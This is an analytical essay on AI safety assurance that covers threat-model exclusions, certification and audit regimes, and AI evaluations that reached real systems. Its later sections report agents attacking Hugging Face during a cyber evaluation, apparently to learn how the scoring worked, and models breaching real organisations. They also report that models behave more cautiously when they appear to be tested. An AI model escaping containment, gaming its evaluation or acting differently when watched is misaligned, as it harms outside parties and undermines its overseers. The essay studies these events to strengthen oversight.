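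### Unknown, gradual and combined harms

Collman and colleagues compare the five frameworks they review with practice in the petroleum industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to document previously unknown risks. Safety staff there assume they have missed something, whereas developers under the five frameworks mostly rely on someone noticing a specific problem in time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about human extinction, published the essay, whose writers expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding. The argument about unknown risks does not depend on that expectation. Several of the frameworks the essay reviews have changed since it was published, but the later scores from Stelling and colleagues support the argument.

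Collman and colleagues want developers to give a numerical estimate of total risk, including unknown risks, even if it is a guess. A developer could base the guess on its past incidents. If five of its last 20 serious incidents did not belong to any domain on its list at the time, it would have reason to doubt that the list covers much more than three quarters of future incidents. The estimate would be rough, since past incidents have been much smaller than the catastrophes that the frameworks address, but it would be better than treating the unlisted risk as zero.

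They also warn that covering 99% of the possible threats can mean stopping only 1% of attacks, because a capable adversary will look for the threats left uncovered. This applies to a determined attacker or to an AI system trying to get around its safeguards. A list that covers most of the danger still prevents most of the harm from accidents, because accidents are not aimed at the gaps.

Such threat models more predictably omit gradual harms. OpenAI's last criterion favours sudden events, and California's definition requires a single incident. Both rules are practical, because slow harms give people time to notice and respond, and are hard to attribute to one model. But people may still respond slowly. If a chatbot's bad advice kills 100 people a year in each of fifty countries, 5,000 people die in a year, and national authorities may not notice anything unusual.

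Some dangers also depend on abilities from more than one domain. A model that cannot break into a well-defended company by technical means might persuade an employee to reveal a password. Tests of technical hacking would underestimate this model, and a developer that had dropped persuasion from its threat model would have no separate test for it. OpenAI partly recognises this by including "successful social engineering attacks when needed" in its research category for long-range autonomy.

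OpenAI's framework also names the combination of cyber skill and autonomy as a risk. A model with both might bypass the isolation and monitoring that contain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents combined the two during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's formal thresholds covered cyber skill, while long-range autonomy was still a research category.

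A short list makes such combinations easier to check, since four domains form only six pairs. A developer could test each pair with a task that needs both abilities, such as breaking into a computer network that can be entered only by deceiving a receptionist.

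## When leaving a threat out is justified

Every threat model leaves something out, because assessors have limited time and buyers want a claim short enough to read. Some threats are excluded because there is evidence that they are minor, and others only because they are hard to study or defend against. Readers who can't tell which reason applies may assume that an unexamined threat is small.

### Six reasons for an exclusion

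Assessors and developers usually defend an exclusion with one of six reasons:

1. Another safeguard handles the threat.
2. The threat is too unlikely.
3. The harm is too small.
4. The system adds nothing to the threat.
5. Nobody can measure the threat yet.
6. Nobody can defend against it at an acceptable cost.

A simple formula helps to separate them. Let p be the expected number of times a year that the threat occurs, s the chance that it gets past the other safeguards, and h the average loss when it does. The expected yearly loss is

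> R = p × s × h.

The first three reasons are that s, p or h is small. The fourth is that R is no larger than the loss the same threat would cause without the system. All four are claims about risk that evidence can support or refute.

If the invoice company leaves stolen bank credentials out of its threat model because its bank phones to confirm unusual transfers, it needs evidence that the bank does so for payments of €9,000 as well as €900,000. The safeguard must also be independent of the threat, so a manager who reads only the agent's summaries is not a safeguard against false ones. Tallam's five-plane architecture assumes the integrity of the hardware, which is reasonable for a buyer who knows that someone else has tested it.

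To show that a threat is too unlikely to include, the company needs long records or a good physical explanation. Two years without a break-in at the server room are weak evidence, because even if break-ins averaged 1.5 a year, about 5% of two-year periods would have none. Past records are even less useful for predicting attackers, who change their methods when the old ones stop working.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the automatic control system MCAS. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident that happened because engineers failed to check a system against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not cover all the hazards.

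Small harms can add up. Overpaying by €12 on each of 5,000 invoices a year loses €60,000. The evidence for leaving a threat out therefore has to limit both the number and the size of losses, including losses to others. A payment that arrives a month late costs the company nothing but may leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff.

Claiming that a system adds no risk requires a comparison with what happened before it was used. The company might argue that it can leave out the threat of inflated invoices because clerks paid them too. It could test this by giving the same 500 invoices to the clerks and the agent. If the clerks miss one inflated invoice in 50 and the agent misses one in ten, the agent adds substantial risk. OpenAI's "net new" criterion requires a similar comparison with the tools available in about 2021.

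### Unmeasured and expensive threats

When nobody can measure a threat, at least one of the three quantities in the formula is unknown, so R could be tiny or enormous. The assessor can show which tests they tried or considered and why the results would have meant little. That is a good reason for leaving out the assessment, but not for thinking the risk is low. OpenAI's measurability criterion has the same limitation.

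The high cost of preventing a risk doesn't make the risk low either. Suppose the company worries that the firm hosting its language model will leak its correspondence. It could run a model on its own computers for €60,000 a year, which would cut the expected annual loss from €40,000 to €5,000. The company is right not to spend €60,000 to save €35,000, but it still faces an expected loss of €40,000 a year. If the agent saves only €30,000 a year in staff time, the company would do better not to use it at all.

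To justify excluding a threat because the defence costs too much, a company therefore needs to show the price of the defence, the loss it would prevent, and the prices of cheaper partial defences. The company must also estimate the remaining risk and count it in the total. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, excluded threats made up 83% of the remaining risk, and that share would have been the same whatever the reason for excluding them.

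The company can sometimes limit a harm whose probability it can't measure. Even if nobody knows how often a false summary will deceive a manager, the company can require a second signature above €20,000 and limit one manager's approvals to €50,000 a month. If every invoice she approved were false, the company would lose at most €600,000 a year. The directors can then debate whether that maximum loss is acceptable, and they may find it far too high.

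### Accidents that a plant must withstand

Nuclear engineers decide systematically which dangers a design must cover. They can't analyse every possible storm, flood and impact, because there are infinitely many. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers instead define justified worst cases, called design-basis events, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest projectile that might hit the reactor building. Engineers can also use a distribution of events instead of a single worst case.

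The method is efficient because one analysis covers many cases. If E is the energy of the worst projectile in the design basis, the engineers aim to show that

> for every impact of energy e ≤ E, the plant stays safe.

They can often establish this by analysing the impact at E, since a wall that stops the heaviest projectile will normally stop lighter ones too. Someone still has to decide what is credible. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this judgment depends on an uncertain model of the world, and a mistake in it can leave a real danger outside the design basis.

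The method also works in security, where a design-basis threat describes the most capable attacker that a system must resist. It works less well for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be difficult to list a set of events with adequate coverage, and the invoice agent illustrates one reason. Emails cannot be ranked from harmless to deceptive the way projectiles can be ranked from light to heavy. A model that resists a 500-word attack may follow the instructions in a 20-word one, so no single email can serve as the worst case for all the others.

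Engineers can still try to limit the loss from events beyond the design basis and make recovery possible, though they don't promise that the plant will come through undamaged. Bloomfield and Rushby describe four states that a system can be in: working properly, in error, failed in a safe or low-loss way, and failed with serious loss. A designer can make the last state less likely even when its cause is one they never considered. For the invoice agent, a switch that stops all payments would help against a new type of fraud as well as a familiar one.

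Recovery is possible for some harms, such as a payment that a bank may be able to recall, but not for others, such as a leaked price list. Spare capacity and varied components also cost money, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that they can make a system worse at handling the ordinary faults it was designed for. Beyond-design-basis planning is therefore a reason to worry less about excluding threats whose harm can be reversed, but it offers much less reassurance about excluding threats whose harm can't be.

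### The Windows 2000 evaluation

In October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had earned a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The certification programme took years and cost millions of dollars.

The evaluators had used the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which describes protection against accidental or casual attempts to breach security, suitable for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile is not meant for systems that need protection from determined, well-funded attackers. It assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile. Every other computer the system communicates with must be under the same management and follow the same security policy.

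The profile lists no explicit threats. Its requirements come from three policies: only authorised people may use the system, they may access only the information they need, and they are accountable for what they do with it.

Jonathan Shapiro, a researcher in operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, thought the certificate confirmed how inadequate Windows security was. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he wrote that the profile, in everyday terms, meant users shouldn't connect the computer to the internet, run email, or install software unless they trust its developer completely. He argued that a high assurance level doesn't help when the requirements are weak, because it only makes the buyer more certain that the product meets them. He also claimed that evaluators at EAL4 inspect essentially none of the code.

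Shapiro acknowledged, in Microsoft's defence, that no more complete profile for operating systems had been standardised at the time. He also did not think that commercial systems based on Unix were any better.

In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), Jarvis replied that EAL4 does require evaluators to examine some of the code, and quoted the official evaluation method as evidence. Jarvis seems to be right. Shapiro had given a milder account in *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), a few days after the announcement. He wrote that EAL4 evaluators examine the design documents and that the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 is meaningful.

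Jarvis agreed that the requirements could not protect a computer connected to the internet, but said nobody had claimed they could. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) made a similar defence, calling Windows 2000 "securable" rather than secure. An administrator had to install it on approved hardware, patch it, and configure it as the evaluators had. Even then, the certificate did not cover its email services, web-based applications or firewall functions.

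Other defenders pointed to what customers required. Ray Potter, who had run a vendor's certification programme, wrote in a comment on Schneier's *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (2005) that many government buyers required this profile, so Microsoft could hardly ignore them. He also thought it very likely that users weren't running the evaluated configuration.

These replies show that Microsoft did not hide the exclusion, which anyone could read in the profile. Microsoft's Mike Nash also said publicly that certification did not mean a product was free of all vulnerabilities. But a buyer who read only the announcement would have seen the phrase "real-world scenarios" and no mention of the assumption that users were friendly.

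The replies also give no reason to exclude hostile outsiders. The profile took its requirements from a US defence standard of 1985. Shapiro suggested that the profile's term for the level of risk, "moderate", became customary when computers were not routinely connected to the internet. Outsiders had few ways into such a machine, so leaving them out of the threat model may have been sensible. By 2002 many of the machines were online, but nothing in the process had required anyone to reconsider the exclusion.

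The profile remained in use for several more years, and versions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 later received certificates against it, according to TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News*. According to the post, the profile's assumption of common management implies that a certified system should not be a publicly accessible server. A commenter on Schneier's post recommended a different profile for more demanding environments.

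### Confidential computing and physical access

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider has to trust the provider with its data. Confidential computing reduces this need by using processor features to isolate data while a program is using it. Intel (2026) says that TDX, one of its versions, protects a customer's virtual machine from the provider's system software and the cloud administrator. AMD sells a similar technology called SEV-SNP.

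Both makers exclude attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. Researchers demonstrated several such attacks in 2025. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, defeated the protection in Intel's SGX, which isolates parts of a program. The attacks could also expose attestation keys, which a processor uses to prove to a remote customer that it is genuine.

A third project, TEE.fail, extended the work to newer Intel and AMD systems. Its researchers say that hobbyists could build the equipment for less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, they also claim that the attack breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

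Intel responded to the first two projects by pointing to the limits it had published in 2021, and did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the third project did not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says no fix is planned because physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another report.

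The makers had stated the exclusion before the attacks, so the researchers did not disprove the guarantee as written. But the attacks gave new evidence about the excluded risk, and anyone who had assumed that physical attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory had to reconsider.

The best argument for the exclusion is that other safeguards handle the threat, namely the data centre's locks, guards and cameras. These work well against burglars but less well against the provider's own staff, because the provider controls the building. A customer who buys confidential computing because they distrust the provider can't count the provider's locks as an independent safeguard.

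Confidential computing is still useful to that customer because it can block software access by an administrator who works remotely and may never open a server. The customer needs to know, though, that the protection is weaker against someone in the server room. Intel says that those who rely on a platform should understand its physical protection, which makes the customer responsible for finding out. It adds that providers can use certificates to show which machines they control, but the customer can't tell from a certificate who can enter the room.

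Intel's newer processors offer a mode that detects changes to data in memory and adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. According to Intel's technical paper, this mode makes the machine less reliable because it uses memory space that would otherwise help correct errors. A customer could reasonably decline it for that reason, though the physical risk would remain as large as before.

AMD later showed that a maker can reduce a risk without adding it to the guarantee. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) reported another problem that requires physical access to exploit and falls outside the threat model. AMD had issued fixes anyway, starting in November 2025, and recommended them as an extra layer of defence. The company does not say why it treated this case differently, but an update may have been much cheaper than new hardware.

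### AI evaluations that reached real systems

To test whether their AI models can break into computers, developers give the models practice targets in an isolated environment. If the isolation works, the test can't hurt outsiders, so developers have little reason to analyse that harm separately. Leaving it out depends entirely on the first of the six reasons, that another safeguard handles the threat.

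The isolation failed at two developers in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

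The delay matters because a developer can't reopen an exclusion if it doesn't notice that the reason for it has failed. OpenAI reached its conclusion after the victim's announcement. An alarm for any connection from the test environment to an outside address would have been a better prompt to reopen the exclusion than a news story, as long as the alarm didn't depend on the same settings as the isolation.

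METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack independently, concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. No user had asked for the attack, so a threat model that covered only malicious users would have missed the harm, however thorough its analysis of those users.

Evidence that a test environment is isolated also has to be updated as models become more capable. If ten earlier models stayed inside, they may have been unable to find a way out. The developer needs to deliberately try to break the isolation, using a model at least as capable as the one it is about to test, and repeat this when the model or the environment changes.

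Both companies reconsidered. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training in September, after the chatbot query, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Although the pauses were expensive, both companies stopped relying on an assumption that had failed.

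### A test for exclusions

In a finished safety case of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, the authors must either refute each doubt or accept it as a residual risk. The three cases suggest what an acceptable exclusion needs:

1. **A stated reason.** "Out of scope" only announces the exclusion. The reason should be one of the six, or another that a reader can examine.
2. **Evidence for that reason.** If the reason is a locked door, someone has to check the lock.
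3. **An owner for the remaining risk.** This is a named person or organisation that has accepted the risk and can reduce it or stop using the system.
4. **A condition that reopens the exclusion.** Someone must be able to observe it. "If circumstances change" is too vague, whereas "if the server moves to another building" is clear.

The amount of evidence needed to leave out a threat should depend on the harm it could cause. A sentence may be enough for duplicate payments of €20, while a threat that could bankrupt the company should get a proper study. An exclusion based on missing measurements or high cost can be justified, but the owner then accepts an unknown or possibly high risk, and the certificate should state this.

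The invoice company could record its exclusions as follows. The figures are invented.

| Excluded threat | Reason | Evidence | Owner | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A burglar at the payment gate's server | Another safeguard | Outside inspection of the server room, plus entry logs | IT manager | The server moves, or the logs show an unexplained entry |
| The bank sends a correct payment to the wrong account | Too unlikely | The bank's error rate over millions of payments | Finance director | One misdirected payment |
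| Duplicate payments below €100 | Harm too small | 40 cases last year, at most €4,000 in total | Finance director | More than €2,000 in a quarter |
| Inflated invoices from genuine suppliers | The agent adds nothing | Clerks and agent miss the same share of 500 test invoices | Head of accounts | A model update, or a worse result in a repeat test |
| False summaries that persuade a manager | Not yet measurable | A record of the tests considered, plus limits on what one manager can approve | Finance director | The first loss, or a usable test |
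| A leak by the firm that hosts the model | Defence too expensive | Price of running a model in-house and an estimate of the loss | Managing director | The price falls, or the host reports a breach |

The row on false summaries needs the most scrutiny. The company's first draft might have said that managers check the summaries, but that evidence would have failed because a manager who trusts a summary isn't checking it. "Not yet measurable" is more honest but may be premature. The company could plant false summaries in 30 invoices and count how many a manager approves. If she approves six, her estimated approval rate for invoices with false summaries is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%.

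That trial would give the company a rough value for s, the chance that a false summary gets past the manager. The company still wouldn't know p, the number of false summaries the agent will produce in a year, which depends partly on attackers. The exclusion would become narrower, and the finance director would know that the manager is a poor safeguard. She might then remove the exclusion and pay for an approval screen that takes its figures from company records.

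The duplicate-payment row has a different weakness, because last year's 40 cases came from the agent in its current setting and a faulty update could produce 4,000 in a week. The quarterly limit is useful only if software checks it continuously. If an accountant adds up the duplicates only at the end of March, the company could lose far more than €2,000 before anyone reconsiders the exclusion.

### Threats missing from the list

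A critic could object that the test covers only threats that someone has thought of. No list of exclusions can be complete, and the most dangerous omission may be a threat that nobody could have foreseen. A company that fills in every column of the table could become overconfident.

The objection is correct that reviewers can't be sure a list of threats is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby ask reviewers to accept an argument only when they can't think of new information that would change their judgment, but even that high standard depends on what the reviewers can think of. A well-justified list therefore doesn't show that the remaining risk is low.

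Listing exclusions is still useful. The known exclusions in all three cases mattered: hostile outsiders, people with physical access, and outsiders whom a test might harm. Requiring the people who already knew about a gap to justify it and say when they would reconsider it would have been useful, even if this revealed nothing new.

A certificate can also exclude unknown threats by covering only the threats it names, much like a restrictive operational design domain. A certificate that covers every threat except the listed exclusions is much broader. To justify it, the assessor would need the complete list of threats that the critic rightly says is impossible.

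The company can get a rough idea of how much it has missed by asking two teams to list threats independently. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so it may have found about half of all the threats there are. The estimated total is

> 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two teams' combined list contains 25 threats, which suggests that about five are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. For threats, the estimate is probably too low because both teams tend to think of the obvious ones, and it doesn't measure how serious the missing threats are. Still, if only two threats appeared on both teams' lists, that would be a strong sign that most threats had yet to be found.

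Unlisted threats can have an owner and a reopening condition too. The company could make the finance director responsible for them and stop the agent's payments after any loss above €1,000 whose cause is not on the list. Payments would resume only after she added the threat to the list or explained why it was left out. This rule can work even if nobody predicted the cause, but someone has to notice the loss, and the loss from a leaked price list may never appear in the accounts.

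## What current AI certificates and audits examine

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent has no certificate for its payment gate, but can show a customer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a HITRUST certification for AI security, and an outside auditor's report on the developer of the language model. Even if all three are genuine, the customer could read them without learning what payments the agent can make.

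### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. The organisation chooses which of its activities the system covers. It then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks and the effects on people, selects controls, checks whether they work and corrects what doesn't. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation may leave some out but must give its reasons in a statement of applicability.

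Independent certification bodies carry out the audits. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year. For the invoice agent, an auditor might ask to see the vendor's risk assessment, find out who approved it, and follow one customer's complaint about a duplicate payment through the vendor's records.

The auditor does not certify the agent. Suppose the vendor rated forty payments of €9,900 in an afternoon as unlikely and accepted the risk. The auditor can object if the assessment was careless. If the vendor followed its procedure and applied its own criteria sensibly, the auditor may have nothing to report, even though the customer would bear the loss.

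A certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a vendor that passes has people whose job includes noticing such complaints. The statement of applicability may be more useful than the certificate, because it gives reasons for omissions, which is the first requirement for an acceptable exclusion. The buyer will usually have to ask for it.

### HITRUST and AI security

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, offers a narrower certification. According to a draft edition of its guide, the certification is meant to show that a provider sufficiently mitigates cybersecurity threats to the AI it has deployed. The draft covers 13 threats, including prompt injection, and has up to 44 requirements specific to AI. Later editions may have changed both numbers.

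HITRUST's AI security assessment covers the model, the AI platform and any specialised computing equipment, as well as the IT systems that a HITRUST assessment normally includes. It applies up to 44 AI security requirements, depending on how the assessor tailors it. Two certified vendors may therefore have met different requirements, so a buyer needs the list of requirements as well as the certificate.

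Only providers of AI systems can obtain the certification, so the vendor of the invoice agent could qualify but the company using it could not. This leaves a gap where the payment gate is weakest, at the supplier list, which the customer's own staff maintain.

HITRUST warns in its guide that AI introduces risks beyond cybersecurity, and that certified organisations still have to deal with privacy, ethics and transparency. Certification therefore provides little information about cases like that of the joinery firm that waits two months for its money. It also doesn't give the buyer an attack success rate like the one Narisetty and colleagues measured for Progent.

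The certification lasts one or two years, depending on the HITRUST assessment it is attached to. A vendor could connect the agent to several new tools in that time.

### Grading the audit

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The levels describe how thoroughly outsiders have checked a developer's claims about safety and security. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit with limited access, much like the outside evaluations developers already commission. AAL-4 is continuous verification, designed to remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors, and strong enough to support an international treaty.

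Like the evaluation levels in the Common Criteria, AAL grades describe how thorough an audit is. If auditors with deep access conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor, the audit still has a high grade. A buyer who is told about an AAL-3 audit therefore has to ask what the auditors examined and what they found.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | HITRUST AI security | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
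| What the assessor examines | An organisation's management of AI | Security of an AI system that a provider has deployed | A frontier developer's safety and security claims and practices |
| Requirements | The standard's clauses, with controls the organisation selects and justifies | Up to 44 AI requirements aimed at 13 threats, in the draft edition | The claims and standards chosen for the audit, while the level sets its depth |
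| Duration | Usually three years, with surveillance audits | One or two years | From a limited period at AAL-1 to continuous at AAL-4 |
| What a pass does not show | That any particular AI system is safe | That the system is free of other harms, or that the customer uses it securely | A level alone does not even show that the findings were favourable |
| Unanswered for the invoice agent | Whether the gate works | Whether the customer's supplier list is correct | Whether the finished agent, with its tools, pays correctly |

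Audits at the higher assurance levels are demanding for auditors. No standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit entails, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to a million documents can be as useless as access to none. He said that auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team.

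Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards worry that auditors who work inside a company will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, although Amodei ruled out redacting findings for being unfavourable.

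A model's behaviour may also depend on who appears to be testing it. In August, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the request appeared to come from AI company staff. An auditor who tests under her own name might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Chiodo recommends sampling the model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

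### Illinois and the developer's own framework

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires outside audits for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These details come from the engrossed bill, an official text that predates the governor's signature.

Under that text, a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity and internal use of its models. The text defines catastrophic risk in the same terms as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, the developer must hire a third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section".

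The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

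These are serious requirements, but they concern compliance. An argument that a model is safe because its developer follows a framework has two premises:

1. The developer follows the framework.
2. Following the framework keeps the risk acceptably low.

The Illinois audit gives evidence of whether a developer followed its own framework. Suppose the framework allows release if a model scores below 50% on a test of biological knowledge, and the developer releases a model that scores 48%. The auditor can confirm the score and the decision without judging whether 50% was a sensible limit. If a developer promises 60 days of testing but does only 45, the auditor should report a deviation even if the model is harmless.

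The existing frameworks look weakest on the second premise. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on identifying risks, and the median score was 16%. A developer could pass an audit by fully following one of these frameworks, even if the framework itself scored poorly on identifying risks.

Two provisions bring the audit closer to a judgment about safety. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance may have to consider whether a developer's public claim about a model is true, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks and mitigations, but the developer's report on a new model need only summarise the extent of their involvement, which could be slight.

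A federal scheme might eventually replace part of this. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, including third-party audits. A developer could then comply with those. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't currently look like a candidate.

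### California and the auditors themselves

California has started by regulating AI auditors. GovBuddy's copy of the enacted *SB 813* (2026) shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026. The law covers independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems. CIO Dive reports that on the same day he signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

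SB 813 changed before it became law. In an analysis of an earlier version, the California State Assembly defined a covered audit as either a check that an AI system complies with state law or an assessment under an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could come much closer to an overall safety claim, depending on what the standard required. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the enacted law as asking a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures. Nobody can say what a pass from a Californian verifier will mean until those standards exist.

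Under AB 1405, an unregistered firm may not offer or conduct an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones. But a registered firm can still accept a narrow assignment. If a vendor hires it to examine only the gate's source code, the customer can't learn from the firm's registration who edits the supplier list.

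Other states may follow. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) concluded that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. It supports the general approach of letting developers design their risk practices while public bodies verify their claims.

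### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the signatories to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The accord quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and are meant to keep it from hacking other systems. An internal team checks these controls and fixes problems. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives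 the reports and oversees the fixes.

"As intended" refers to the company's intentions. If a company designs a filter to stop 60% of attacks and the filter stops 60%, it is operating as intended. The accord doesn't require an outsider to judge whether 60% is enough. Yet the signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology itself is operating as intended. That is a claim about the whole system, and the signatories don't give the premises needed to infer it from a claim about controls.

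Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Avani Desai made a sharper version of this criticism in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Readers can check her description of the gap against the accord, and it seems accurate. Her remedies deserve more caution because minimum qualifications and accreditation might well improve audits, but would also favour firms that already have them. To her credit, she also warns that an expensive process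 could exclude smaller developers.

Desai welcomes a new joint product from the American accountants' body AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC. It combines an examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. If an agent gets worse at a random time between tests, the next test will come six weeks later on average, compared with six months for annual tests. That test can detect the problem only if it covers what changed.

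The federal government has promised a broader review. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the interagency Super Intelligence Force announced on 4 October is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

| Instrument | Subject of the assessment | Yardstick | What a favourable result leaves open | Status |
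|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Whether the framework is good enough | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | AI systems and models | State law, plus standards still in preparation | Depends on the standards | Signed September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor | The registry's rules | Everything about a particular AI system | Signed September 2026 |
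| White House accord | A company's controls, monitoring and detection | The company's intentions for them | Whether working controls are sufficient | Voluntary |

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

California's verification law originated in a proposal from Fathom, a nonprofit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes the proposal and argues against it. Under the proposal, the government would define which outcomes count as safe and license private organisations to verify them. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from one of these organisations and gain partial protection from liability. A verifier could lose its licence if its clients failed to meet the standards.

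Freedman argues that this separates technical work from politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and experts would determine whether a system meets that level, which he says could "insulate the facts" from "coercive choices". Competing verifiers would also have a reason to invent better tests, which a government office might be slow to do.

Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI, thinks competition between verifiers would lower standards rather than raise them. Developers choose and pay the verifier, so one that does the legal minimum quickly and cheaply would win the most business. He compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and took a package elsewhere if one agency refused it the top rating. The agencies were certified by the government, but this did not prevent the problem.

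A little arithmetic shows how damaging this kind of shopping can be. Suppose each of five verifiers would correctly reject an unsafe system nine times out of ten, and their errors are independent. A developer who has to accept the first verdict gets a certificate 10% of the time. One who may try all five gets at least one with probability

> 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

None of the five has lowered its standards in this example. If some verifiers do lower them to attract clients, the figure rises further.

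Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, which people also proposed for the rating agencies. This would stop developers from shopping for a favorable verdict, but he objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. His objection seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could assign verifiers at random and still give more of the work to those whose earlier verdicts had proved accurate. Requiring developers to publish failed attempts would also help, because buyers could see how many verifiers had rejected a system. Illinois already requires developers to publish each year's audit, though they still choose the auditor.

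The threat of losing a licence works only if bad verdicts come to light. For an invoice agent they probably would, because a regulator could see in a year's accounts whether certified agents had lost their customers money. Bad verdicts about catastrophic risk are much harder to detect. Suppose careful verification keeps the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and careless verification lets it rise to 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% in the first case and 82% in the second, so a clean decade would hardly show whether the verifier had been careful. Scholl's objection is therefore most convincing for the harms that frontier frameworks address.

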